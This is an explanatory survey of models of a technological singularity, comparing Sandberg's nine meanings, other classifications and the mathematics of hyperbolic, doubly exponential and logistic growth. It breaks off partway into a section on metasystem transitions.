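# Models of a technological singularity: the mechanisms they propose and where they disagree

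## What "technological singularity" means and how surveys sort the models

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes so fast, or changes so much in kind, that human affairs cannot continue as before. In the best-known version, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine designs a better one, and machines soon far surpass human intelligence. Researchers have also derived similar breaks, without assuming intelligent machines, from equations for the growth of populations, cities and knowledge. Writers disagree about what would cause a singularity and whether it would take hours or generations. They also disagree about what the word means, which matters because evidence for one kind of singularity often doesn't support another.

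### Where the word comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann appears to have been the first to use "singularity" in this sense. In a 1958 tribute to him, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and the resulting changes in human life. These made history seem to be approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to surpass every human at every intellectual task could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

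In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted both men and combined their ideas. He adopted von Neumann's word "singularity" but remarked that von Neumann still seemed to have "normal progress" in mind, whereas Vinge meant the creation of minds greater than human. Without such minds, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He expected superhuman minds within thirty years, and wrote that he would be surprised if they arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge (2010) stood by those dates in *The Technological Singularity*, his notes for a talk.

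Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilization before the middle of this century. The American writer Henry Adams predicted something similar before the First World War, when the idea did not yet have this name. Adams measured technological progress by how much coal society burned. In 1909 he published what Eden and colleagues believe is the first drawing of history as a curve that climbs towards a vertical line. By his formulas, the curve would end in about 2025.

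Eden and colleagues trace the word "singularity" less to mathematics than to black holes. At the centre of a black hole, in theory, quantities such as density become infinite and lose their meaning. Around the centre lies an event horizon, from behind which no signal can escape. One reader of the *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of questions and answers on the safety of AI, objected that physics works at an event horizon and fails only at or near the singularity itself. The metaphor therefore conflates the place where the equations break down with the boundary past which an outsider cannot see. Another reader pointed out that Vinge's 1993 essay doesn't mention black holes, although he had used the image in a magazine article ten years earlier.

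Vinge's essay conflates several ideas about the singularity. He opens with the acceleration of technology as the central feature of the century, then predicts entities of greater than human intelligence, which create still more intelligent ones on a shorter time scale. He calls the singularity a point where "our models must be discarded". He writes that superhumanity is its essence, but later says the same of the "intellectual runaway". A world could have the first without the second if it contained one superhuman mind that never managed to improve itself or build a successor.

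### Sandberg's nine meanings

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford tried to separate such meanings and match each with the formal models others had built for it. He presented the paper in 2010 at a workshop in Lugano that followed AGI-10, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability). Sandberg (2011), in *Models of a Singularity*, restated the scheme in an extended abstract for a planned book chapter. Max More and Natasha Vita-More reprinted the 2010 paper as Sandberg (2013) in their anthology *The Transhumanist Reader*.

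He found nine meanings in the literature and gave each a letter. In the table, exponential growth means growth at a constant percentage rate, and a logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that steepens and then flattens out.

| | Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil, inventor and author; John Smart, futurist |
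| B | Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Gary Flake, computer scientist |
| C | Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves and gain more intelligence, in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good; Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | Technology creates an intelligence greater than human | The Singularity Institute, a research group |
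| E | Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman minds make the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| F | Phase transition | The world shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when posthumans succeed humans | Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, priest and palaeontologist; Valentin Turchin, cyberneticist |
| G | Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both the payoffs and the instability, until a crisis forces different dynamics | Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West, physicists |
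| H | Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve, and the singularity is the moment when acceleration turns into deceleration | Theodore Modis, physicist and forecaster |
| I | Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some field reaches infinity in finite time | Few, if any |

The nine meanings are of different kinds. Accelerating change, the inflexion point and infinite progress describe the shape of a curve. The intelligence explosion and the complexity disaster are mechanisms that might produce such a curve, superintelligence is an outcome, and the prediction horizon concerns what observers can know rather than how fast anything grows. A single model can therefore involve several meanings, and Sandberg assigns two or three to most of the models he reviews. He admits that writers also combine the meanings freely. Some meanings imply others, but he thinks people have often merged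 things that are likely to happen together even though they need not.

An intelligence explosion would produce superintelligence, because a loop of self-improvement that runs far enough must create a mind smarter than any human. But superintelligence can also emerge without an explosion. In the simplest model that Sandberg discusses, machine ability grows linearly and passes a fixed human level without accelerating.

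Accelerating change is compatible with both an inflexion point and infinite progress, but those two exclude each other, at least for the same quantity, because growth that levels off at a ceiling never reaches infinity. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so we cannot tell from past acceleration alone which of them lies ahead. Modis collected a list of turning points in the history of the universe and concluded that complexity follows a logistic curve, with the present about halfway up. According to Sandberg, Kurzweil replotted the same data and found the rate of fundamental change doubling every decade.

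Besides the nine meanings, Sandberg draws two distinctions. A singularity may be local, meaning that one entity or a small group takes off in capability, or global, meaning a broad development of the whole economy. It may also be fast or slow, running at the speed of computers, hardware development, human life or history. People who predict an intelligence explosion may therefore have quite different events in mind, such as a single program that outgrows its laboratory over a weekend, or decades in which thousands of firms use each generation of software to write the next. The first would leave hardly any trace in economic statistics beforehand, while the second should show up in them early. Sandberg accordingly holds that long historical data series can test only singularities that grow out of a large process already under way. Such data probably cannot support or refute an intelligence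 explosion or a prediction horizon.

His own interest is in growth, so he concentrates on accelerating change, self-improving technology, intelligence explosions and complexity disasters, with some attention to the inflexion point. He doesn't expect the resulting models to forecast dates. Following the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen, he warns against taking them too literally, since any model includes only a few features of the world. They are useful because whoever writes one down has to state the assumptions, and other people can then change an assumption and see how the result changes.

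Vinge expected each generation of minds to create the next "on a still-shorter time scale", but this does not settle whether infinitely many generations would fit into a finite time. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years. If the generations instead take a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on, each is still quicker than the last, but the total time grows without limit. It takes more than 12,000 of these generations to fill the first ten years. Sandberg makes the general point that whether shrinking doubling times end in infinity or only in faster growth depends on the exact form of the equation.

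### Three other classifications

Sandberg thought his nine meanings fell into three large groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom with noticing these groups first, in 1998.

In his comments on Vinge, Bostrom distinguished three claims. Verticality is the claim that technology will at some point develop at extreme speed, Superintelligence that minds greater than human will be created, and Unpredictability that nobody can know beforehand what will come afterwards. Vinge seemed to hold all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there was no singularity or that there was one whose nature Vinge had got wrong. He considered this a purely verbal question, but one people should settle to avoid talking past each other.

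He also argued that Unpredictability was probably false. It is a very strong claim because it rules out any knowledge of the later world. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make a singularity go well, because no present action would have foreseeable effects. Bostrom thought people could foresee some things. If several superintelligent agents competed, economic rationality would still constrain them. If their makers succeeded in choosing their values, those values would help predict what the agents did with the world. That success is far from assured, and Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could prevent it. His scheme is less useful for comparing models because it contains no mechanisms. His three terms do not distinguish Verticality caused by self-improving software from Verticality caused by a growing population with more inventors.

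Yudkowsky sorted by argument. In *Three Major Singularity Schools*, an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), he gave each school a modest core claim and a bold strong one:

- Accelerating Change, the school of Kurzweil. The core claim is that technological change feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, from which one can predict with fair precision when new technologies will arrive.
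- Event Horizon, the school of Vinge. The core claim is that minds above the human level will make the future different in kind. The strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because to know what a smarter mind would do one would have to be at least as smart.
- Intelligence Explosion, the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. The core claim is that minds which can improve intelligence close a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and that the process surges to superintelligence before it meets physical limits.

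Yudkowsky observed that the three schools' core claims support each other, but their strong claims tend to contradict each other. Someone who extends today's rate of progress in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts the strong claims of both other schools by predicting what was supposed to be unpredictable and assuming that faster minds will not speed up chip design. This is the most useful point in any of the surveys because it shows which claims a believer in "the singularity" has to choose between. The strong Event Horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with the chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level, but a spectator who can't predict any of the moves may still be confident about who will win.

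Yudkowsky left out the inflexion point on purpose. He argued that a school of thought needs premises and a conclusion, and that the old Extropian FAQ, a transhumanist document, only defined the singularity as the time of fastest technological development. This is a fair objection to the FAQ, but less so to Modis, who did argue from historical data, though perhaps poorly. Yudkowsky's three schools also omit phase transitions and complexity disasters. They have no obvious place for Sornette's case for a coming crisis, which rests on curves fitted to population and financial data.

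Eden and colleagues, introducing a book of essays, sort the models by outcome. In their first scenario, software minds improve themselves in a runaway reaction and become superintelligent. In the second, people enhance their own abilities until a posthuman race emerges. They cite Vinge, among others, for the first scenario, but his singularity could begin with either kind of mind, which shows a limit of the division. Of the four routes to superhuman intelligence he lists, one is biological improvement of the human mind and another is interfaces so intimate that the user and the computer together count as superhuman.

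Eden and colleagues count a text as part of the subject if and only if it involves both acceleration and discontinuity. This test is stricter than Sandberg's list. It excludes scenarios in which machines overtake humanity at a steady pace, because nothing accelerates, and scenarios in which change accelerates but never breaks with the past. Exponential growth arguably belongs to the second group, since its proportional growth rate is constant and no point on the curve is special.

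The same requirement exposes a gap in what they call the Argument from Acceleration. Its premises are that technological progress has long been accelerating, that the acceleration will probably continue for several more decades, and that if it does, the achievements will be so great that bodies, minds, societies and economies change radically. Critics such as Modis dispute the second premise, arguing that periods of acceleration always level off. But the discontinuity depends on the third premise, and someone who accepts every growth curve in the literature can still ask why continued acceleration should at some point lead to a break with the past.

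### Objections to the word and to the idea

The word has so many meanings that some critics want to abandon it. Sandberg cites one of them, Tim Tyler, author of the essay *The Singularity is Nonsense*. Sandberg agrees that the number of meanings is unfortunate and has caused confusion. The word has even led people to assume that every technological singularity involves a mathematical one, an actual infinity, and to conclude that they can ignore the whole subject as unphysical. He still keeps the word, but sorts its meanings.

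In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) instead dropped the word "singularity" in favour of "intelligence explosion" and "machine superintelligence". He complained that writers had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had picked up an aura of techno-utopianism. He also declined to rest his case on curves of past economic growth. Dropping the word is plainly the better choice for a book about one of Sandberg's nine meanings. A survey, however, needs a name for what the population, economic and AI models have in common, and a reader of Sandberg can at least ask which of his lettered meanings applies.

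People outside the specialist literature seldom define the term. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced that the singularity had arrived, and added that the transition was part of a single exponential curve with no one decisive tipping point. In Sandberg's terms, that is accelerating change. It is hardly a singularity by the standard of Eden and colleagues, because it has no discontinuity. A listener who knew the term from Vinge would have heard a much more alarming claim than the one Altman made.

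Another objection is that the idea of a singularity assumes technological determinism, the doctrine that technology develops along its own path whatever people decide. Sandberg replies that several, if not all, of the nine concepts could apply even if large trends emerged from countless small decisions that were not predetermined, as long as those decisions were not completely random. Population models omit individual couples, and nobody accuses them of biological determinism for that. He grants that technology might depart unpredictably from any simple model, but he thinks past trends suggest that large-scale development is often stable.

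This works as a defence of the modelling, but the comparison with population also shows that a trend that depends on people's decisions can change when those decisions do. Sandberg himself notes that world population closely followed an accelerating curve until about 1970 and has departed from it since, in large part because people chose to have fewer children.

His reply doesn't cover everyone the critics have in mind. Vinge did hold that the singularity was inevitable if it was possible at all. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation gives such a compelling competitive advantage that a ban merely ensures someone else gets there first. This claim is about competition between people, which the growth equations don't include, so it needs its own evidence. Vinge still left some room for choice. He compared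 humanity to someone about to start an avalanche, who is free to set the initial conditions but may not know which nudge is the right one.

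## Exponential growth, faster growth and growth to infinity

Sandberg writes the simplest equation for knowledge that feeds on itself as

X′ = gX^φ

Here X is the amount of knowledge, or of anything else that grows, and X′ is its yearly rate of change. The constant g scales that rate, and the growth exponent φ (phi) determines how strongly it depends on X. With φ = 0, every year adds the same amount. With φ = 1, doubling X doubles the yearly addition, and with φ = 2, doubling X quadruples it. Any φ above 1 means increasing returns, because doubling X more than doubles the yearly addition.

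### From slow growth to infinity

Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, gX^(φ−1). It falls as X grows if φ is below 1, stays at g if φ is exactly 1, and rises if φ is above 1. If X₀ is the amount at the start and t the number of years since then, the solutions are:

- For φ between 0 and 1, X = [X₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)gt]^(1/(1−φ)). X grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When φ is a half, X eventually grows like the square of time.
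- For φ = 1, X = X₀e^(gt). This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/g.
- For φ above 1, the first formula applies again, but 1 − φ is now negative. The square bracket therefore shrinks by the same amount every year and hits zero at the date T = X₀^(1−φ)/(g(φ−1)). Since X is that bracket raised to a negative power, X becomes infinite at T. This is hyperbolic growth, and T is its finite-time singularity.

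If X₀ = 1 and g = 0.02, growth starts at 2 per cent a year whatever φ is. X then doubles every 34.7 years for ever if φ = 1, but reaches infinity in year 500 if φ = 1.1.

| Year | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 29 | 55 | 165 |
| 300 | 110 | 403 | 9,500 |
| 400 | 357 | 3,000 | 9.8 million |
| 450 | 613 | 8,100 | 10 billion |
| 500 | 1,024 | 22,000 | infinite |

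Growth reaches infinity on a definite date because each doubling takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before. With φ = 1.1, the first doubling takes 33.5 years and each later one takes 6.7 per cent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 500 years in total.

Sandberg says his most solid finding is that even small increasing returns in a growth model can produce radical growth. The table supports this, but only in the long run. With φ = 1.1, X is about a quarter larger after a century than it would have been under plain exponential growth, a difference that someone living through that century might well not notice. The time to the singularity equals 1 divided by the product of the starting growth rate and (φ − 1), so smaller increasing returns delay it proportionally. With φ = 1.01, the singularity is 5,000 years away, and X in year 400 is about 4,200 instead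 of 3,000. These results also assume that φ stays constant. In the φ = 1.1 column, X must grow ten-billion-fold by year 450 without the returns weakening at all, which is a demanding assumption for any real process.

The economist Robert Solow had used the same arithmetic as an objection. In *Perspectives on Growth Theory*, Solow (1994) criticised models in which output rises exactly in proportion to capital, the equivalent of φ = 1. Growth peters out if the exponent is slightly below 1, whereas output becomes infinite in a finite time if it is slightly above. He took an exponent of 1.05, at which 20 per cent more capital yields a bit more than 21 per cent more output, a deviation that he thought might be impossible to detect in data. He calculated that a country like Germany or France would then reach infinite output in about 200 years. His figures imply that the capital stock already grows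 by 10 per cent a year. At 2 per cent it would take 1,000 years, but his argument would still hold. Delaying infinite output for a million years at that rate would require an exponent of about 1.00005, which nobody could distinguish from 1.

### The zone in between

When the rate of change of X is proportional to a power of X, written gX^φ, growth that is faster than exponential always ends in a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this is not true if gX^φ is replaced with an arbitrary function f(X). For some functions, growth is faster than exponential and its percentage rate rises without limit, but X does not reach infinity in finite time.

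His main example is X′ = X log X. The percentage growth rate is log X, which rises by about 0.69 each time X doubles, so successive doubling times shrink roughly like 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these fractions grows without limit, so X does not become infinite in a finite time. Its growth is doubly exponential, meaning that log X itself grows exponentially. If the logarithm is squared, giving X′ = X(log X)², doubling times shrink like 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. These fractions have a finite sum, so X becomes infinite in a finite time, which is a singularity.

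The general test works the same way, but with tiny steps instead of doublings. A step of size dX takes time dX/f(X), the distance divided by the speed. Adding up these times from X₀ to infinity gives the integral of 1/f(X). X reaches infinity at a finite date if this integral converges, meaning that the sum is finite, and never does if it diverges. Ord adds that f(X) must stay positive all the way up, since otherwise growth stalls.

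Solow had already given this test in a footnote, where he also noted that some functions with increasing returns fail it. The economist Ihor Kendiukhov applied it to self-improving AI in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020), and observed that the integral converges for any function that grows faster than some power of X with an exponent above 1. This condition is sufficient for a singularity but not necessary, because X(log X)² grows more slowly than every such power and still has one. The table gives the long-run shapes that Ord derives, leaving out constants.

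| Rate of change f(X) | Long-run shape of X | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | t | No |
| √X | t² | No |
| X | e^t | No |
| X log X | e^(e^t) | No |
| X log X · log(log X) | e^(e^(e^t)) | No |
| X(log X)² | e^(1/(T−t)) | Yes |
| X^1.001 | 1/(T−t)^1000 | Yes |
| X² | 1/(T−t) | Yes |
| e^X | −log(T−t) | Yes |

A function can have a singularity and still grow slowly until shortly before it. The last function in the table lags behind every hyperbola until just before T. A function without a singularity can also stay far ahead of one with a singularity for a long time, as a variant of the worked example shows. Suppose X again starts at 1 and initially grows at 2 per cent, but its growth rate is 2 per cent times (1 + log X). X then has no singularity, yet it reaches about 600 in year 100 and about 2 followed by 23 zeros in year 200, when the curve with φ = 1.1 has reached only 165. The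 singular curve overtakes it only a minute fraction of a second before year 500.

It is less clear how likely a real process is to fall into this zone. Economists already regard φ = 1 as a knife-edge case that an actual exponent is unlikely to match exactly, and the zone seems even narrower. Ord replies that it looks this narrow only if one assumes that growth follows a power of X and picks the exponent at random. The two factors in X log X could have different sources. If X is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log X because they learn a little from one another, their combined output is proportional to X log X. He concedes that the process could easily leave the zone if ideas get harder to find. He would treat the zone as a footnote if not for a separate argument that it is much wider when growth happens in discrete rounds.

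### Whether an infinity discredits a model

Some economists reject any equation that yields an infinite amount of knowledge, because nobody expects that to happen. Hakenes and Irmen (2005), in *On the Long-Run Evolution of Technological Knowledge*, made the most systematic version of this argument. They set two conditions for a plausible history of knowledge. It must not become infinite at a finite date, a requirement they took from Solow, and it should approach zero in the infinite past without reaching zero at any finite date.

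If knowledge X follows X′ = gX^φ with φ above 1, it is positive at every past date but becomes infinite at a finite future date, which is a singularity. With φ below 1, knowledge stays finite at every future date but was zero at a finite past date, 500 years before the start in the worked example with φ = 0.9. People would have begun to learn from no knowledge at all, and the equation doesn't determine when, because it also allows knowledge to stay at zero for any length of time. Only φ = 1, exponential growth, keeps knowledge above zero throughout the past and finite throughout the future.

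This does not prove that knowledge grows exponentially. A plausible history would require φ to equal exactly 1, which Hakenes and Irmen describe as roughly an event of probability zero. When they add a population that grows at a constant rate and does the research, even φ = 1 does not give a plausible history. Going back in time, the population shrinks so quickly that knowledge stops declining and levels off above zero, so knowledge would have existed before people did. In that version, a plausible history requires φ below 1 and precisely the right starting value. They conclude that the standard equations behave well in both the distant past and the distant future only by coincidence, and suggest that economists might try discrete steps, random influences or a different equation.

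Sandberg sees no reason why a highly abstract model of a complicated process should hold over an infinite span of time. It may describe present and near-future growth well and then fail when factors that it omits become important. His disagreement with Hakenes and Irmen is about how much an equation has to explain. They object to treating the starting value as a historical given, because this tacitly assumes that some break occurred just before the start. Sandberg in effect accepts such breaks. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would be an obvious example, since it begins only once there is a machine good enough to design machines. Sandberg's position is the stronger one. The condition on the past is a weak objection to a model of modern research, which is not meant to apply to the Stone Age. The condition on the future shows only that the equation must stop being accurate some time before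 T.

Sandberg also complains that economists pick equations that rule out explosive growth from the outset. A companion paper, *Long-Run Growth and the Evolution of Technological Knowledge* (Hakenes and Irmen, 2007), supports him. Hakenes and Irmen use an equation from physics to describe the Industrial Revolution as a smooth take-off. In the equation's original form, the growth rate eventually rises like the square root of time. This is super-exponential but never produces a singularity, so it already satisfies their condition on the future. They still modify the equation "to prevent superexponential growth", because incomes in industrialised countries have grown at a nearly constant rate since the take-off. But that record of the past two centuries doesn't show that superexponential growth is impossible.

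Sandberg uses gravity to show that a useful theory may contain infinities. In Newton's theory, the attraction between two point masses becomes infinite when the distance between them is zero, and astronomers still use the theory to compute orbits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* explains that Einstein's general relativity makes singularities unavoidable in some real circumstances, and that what they signify is still a matter of research. But an infinity can also be a sign of a bad model. The Institute for Advanced Study describes an early model of the atom that contained a singularity. Physicists saw at once that it was wrong, and within a few decades they had replaced it with quantum theory, which has no singularity there.

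So reaching infinity is not enough reason to accept or reject a growth model, and Sandberg would judge one by how well it fits the past and present. By that standard, growth models are much less well supported than theories of gravity. Physicists have checked general relativity to many decimal places in regions far from any singularity, whereas growth models rest on rough estimates of one planet's history.

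To Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who study physical systems that fail abruptly, world population seemed to be heading for infinity, which is impossible on a finite Earth. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they write that singularities do not exist in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They compare this change to a phase transition, such as the freezing of water.

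Part of this follows from the mathematics. If growth keeps to a hyperbolic curve until shortly before T, something must change by then, but Ord lists ways the change could be gradual. A ceiling on X would bend the hyperbola into an S-shaped curve, a maximum growth rate would turn it into a fast exponential, and a maximum gain per year would turn it into a straight line. The change also needn't come close to T. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity at about 2052, yet population growth had peaked in 1970. They interpret this as a sign that the transition has already begun. That interpretation makes the claim of a regime change hard to refute, because an early departure from the curve supports it as much as a late one.

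Even if a quantity did become infinite, the event might be harmless. Ord gives the example of a machine's mean time between failures, which goes to infinity if the machine becomes perfectly reliable, while its share of correct answers only reaches 100 per cent. He uses a term from physics, "coordinate singularity", for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations for a black hole contained one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that a change of coordinates removes it. Taking logarithms doesn't remove a singularity, because if X exceeds every limit by some date, so does log X. But it can turn super-exponential growth into something slower, so whether growth is super-exponential depends more on the scale than whether there is a singularity does.

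### Why measurements cannot settle which equation holds

The convergence test depends on f(X) all the way to infinity, while any set of data covers a finite stretch. Suppose that economists in the worked example have measured growth while X rose from 1 to 1,000, and consider two rules that might govern it:

- The growth rate is 2 per cent times X^0.1. This is the case φ = 1.1, with infinity in year 500.
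- The growth rate is 2 per cent times (1 + 0.144 log X). This rule has no singularity.

Under both rules, growth speeds up from 2 per cent to 4 per cent a year over the measured range. Within that range the two rates always differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point, and X reaches 1,000 in year 249 under the first rule and year 240 under the second. No historical statistics are accurate enough to tell the two rules apart. By year 400 the first gives 9.8 million and the second about 3.4 million, and they diverge completely from each other only after that. A third rule could match the first exactly up to X = 1,000 and then keep growth at 4 per cent a year for ever, and no measurement below 1,000, however precise, could rule it out.

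Rising growth rates are weaker evidence of a coming singularity than they appear. Ord imagines a measure of AI ability that grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, the measure follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and never becomes infinite. He still thinks an exponent above 1 over the measured range counts in favour of an explosion and one below 1 counts against it. Neither is decisive, because stronger returns at higher levels can make up for weak returns in one range.

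Noise makes it harder to identify hyperbolic growth and predict when it will explode. When Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolic curves directly to their population and economic series, they found many solutions whose errors differed by only a few per cent, too little to choose between them. Kendiukhov simulated growth with φ = 2 and random shocks. In runs with identical settings, growth exploded after roughly 26, 85 or 180 periods, and in some runs it did not explode within the 200 periods simulated. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential.

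Randomness does not always remove the singularity, however. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) hoped that it would make infinite output possible but not inevitable in his model of the world economy. When he fitted the model to 12,000 years of estimates, the chance that output would never explode was 1 in 10^69. The two results are compatible because Kendiukhov asked whether the explosion comes within a fixed time, while Roodman asked whether it comes at all. Roodman's probability also holds only if his equation is correct, which a finite record can't establish.

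The remaining option is to argue from the mechanism, asking why returns should increase and whether the cause will persist at much higher levels of X. Ord also recommends watching how the measured exponent changes. Under the first of the two rules above, it stays at 1.1, while under the second it falls from 1.14 to 1.07 as X goes from 1 to 1,000. This would be a useful clue if economists could measure exponents that precisely, but Solow doubted that they could tell 1.05 from 1.

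## Singularities without acceleration

Some models in Sandberg's survey produce a singularity without any rise in the growth rate. Depending on the model, machines improve steadily until they surpass people, growth levels off, separate systems merge into a larger one, or the future becomes impossible to forecast. Since progress need not speed up, it isn't obvious what would be abrupt about the result.

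### Machines that pass a fixed human level

In the simplest model, human ability is a constant X, and machine ability rises by the same amount every year, Y = a + bt. Machine ability passes human ability once, without speeding up. The change seems sudden because of how people perceive ability. They notice small differences in human ability but hardly any differences far below it, so Sandberg supposes that perceived machine ability grows like e^(a+bt).

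Suppose b is 0.1 a year. Machines' actual ability rises by the same amount every decade, but they seem to have less than 1 per cent of human ability fifty years before the crossing and 37 per cent ten years before it. They seem 2.7 times as able as people ten years after the crossing, and about 150 times as able fifty years after it.

Sandberg credits the idea to Yudkowsky, who suggested that AI might be progressing fast from a very low level, so nobody would notice until it suddenly passed through the narrow human range. Samuel Butler had made a somewhat similar point in his article "Darwin among the Machines" (1863) and his novel *Erewhon* (1872). Sandberg also quotes Vinge, who thought the best answer to whether computers would ever be as smart as humans was probably "Yes, but only briefly".

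Exponential perception doesn't explain why the jump should come at the human level. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so a mouse that judged machines by its own standard would see an equally sudden jump at the mouse level. Sandberg also leaves open whether the exponential describes only how able machines seem or also how much they can do in the world. If it describes only appearances, the surprise would be a mistake, because anyone who measured Y directly would have decades of warning. If machines' effects on the world also grow exponentially, the change is real, but then the model contains acceleration in the quantity that people care about.

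The model also assumes that the human range is narrow. The time a machine takes to cross it is its width divided by b. If b is 0.1, a range 0.1 wide takes a year to cross and a range 5 wide takes fifty years. Yudkowsky thought the range was narrow because all human brains share nearly the same design, so Einstein and a village idiot differ far less from each other than either does from a chimpanzee.

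For particular skills, the time is measurable. AI Impacts (2020), a research group that collects historical evidence about AI, found these crossing times:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 50 years |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | Beginner to high professional | About 20 years |
| ImageNet, sorting photographs by content | Untrained to trained human | 3 years |

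Chess fits the model badly. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, machines had entered the human range by 1957 at the latest. They therefore spent a short time below the worst human players and decades between the worst and the best. Image classification fits better, since AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) found that programs took more than 14 years to reach the level of untrained humans and three more to reach that of trained humans.

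These are single skills, and a machine with general ability might cross the human range faster. Still, the record of the games suggests a slow crossing, and Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated how long AI would take to get from apparent village idiot to apparent Einstein. He can still hold that machines could become far more intelligent than Einstein. AI systems also outdo experts at some tasks while failing at others that most people find easy, so there may be no single date when machines overtake people. In a version of the model used by economists, machines become cheaper than workers rather than cleverer, and each job can have its own date.

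### Growth that levels off

In the logistic model, the percentage growth rate falls from the start. The equation is

X′ = r(K − X)X

where K is a ceiling and r sets the pace. While X is small, it grows at a nearly constant rate of rK, which looks exponential. The rate then declines towards zero as X approaches K. The amount added each year rises at first, because there is more X to grow, and peaks at rK²/4 when X reaches K/2. This halfway mark is the inflexion point, which some writers take to be the singularity.

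People living through the inflexion point would have no way to tell which year it fell in. If growth starts at 2 per cent a year, it has slowed to 1 per cent by the inflexion point, and the yearly addition stays within 10 per cent of its peak for about 65 years. X goes from 1 per cent of the ceiling to 99 per cent in about 460 years, which is short compared with the roughly 300,000 years that our species has existed. Sandberg therefore describes the transition from a pre-technological state to a maximally advanced one as very brief by historical standards. The logistic curve that Modis fits in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) reaches its halfway mark near 1990.

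Vinge thought progress would level off if there were no singularity. He wrote in 1993 that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers believed, computer hardware might stop improving in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex design work. Machines would be very powerful, but none would ever wake up. He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, though it would also be the end of progress. Writers therefore disagree about whether a curve that levels off can describe a singularity.

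The speed of light rules out endless exponential growth in resources, but it does not make the growth curve logistic. The usual argument for a ceiling is that exponential growth exhausts its resources, and space travel would only postpone this. A civilisation that expands in every direction at the speed of light, c, can reach a volume of 4πc³t³/3 in time t, so its resources eventually grow no faster than t³. The percentage growth rate of t³ is 3/t, which drops below 2 per cent a year after 150 years and below 0.1 per cent after 3,000. This is the case φ = 2/3 of the equation X′ = gX^φ, in which X increases without limit although its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

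The physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived that a system with radius R and total energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits of information, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a system of one kilogram and one metre, Sandberg gives a limit of about 10^43 bits. A one-kilogram drive that holds ten terabytes would have to double its capacity about 98 times to reach it, which would take just under two centuries at one doubling every two years. Sandberg calls such limits very wide and thinks that at most they preclude infinite storage. They give no reason to expect growth in storage to level off soon.

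It is less clear that knowledge has a ceiling. Sandberg suggests that the universe might be finitely complex, with a limited number of useful facts to discover, and that new facts become harder to find as more become known. The factor (K − X)/K in the equation can then be read as the share of finds that would be new if researchers came across facts at random. Once they knew 90 per cent of all the facts, nine finds in ten would be repeats. The other factor, X, reflects how existing knowledge helps researchers find more.

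Researchers don't search at random, however, and mathematics has infinitely many theorems, though perhaps not infinitely many useful ones. The ceiling's position also matters more than its existence, because a distant ceiling barely slows growth. If people know 1 per cent of what there is to know, growth still runs at 99 per cent of its initial rate. Sandberg adds that other forms of value might keep growing after knowledge stops.

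### Systems that merge into a larger one

The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin used the term metasystem transition for the emergence of a new level of organisation or control, in which several systems join into a larger one that regulates them. At first the regulation is rudimentary and mostly coordinates the parts, but later the parts specialise and the control becomes more effective. Multicellular life began with such a transition. Cells in an animal's body differ from one another more than their free-living ancestors did, and most die if they leave the body.

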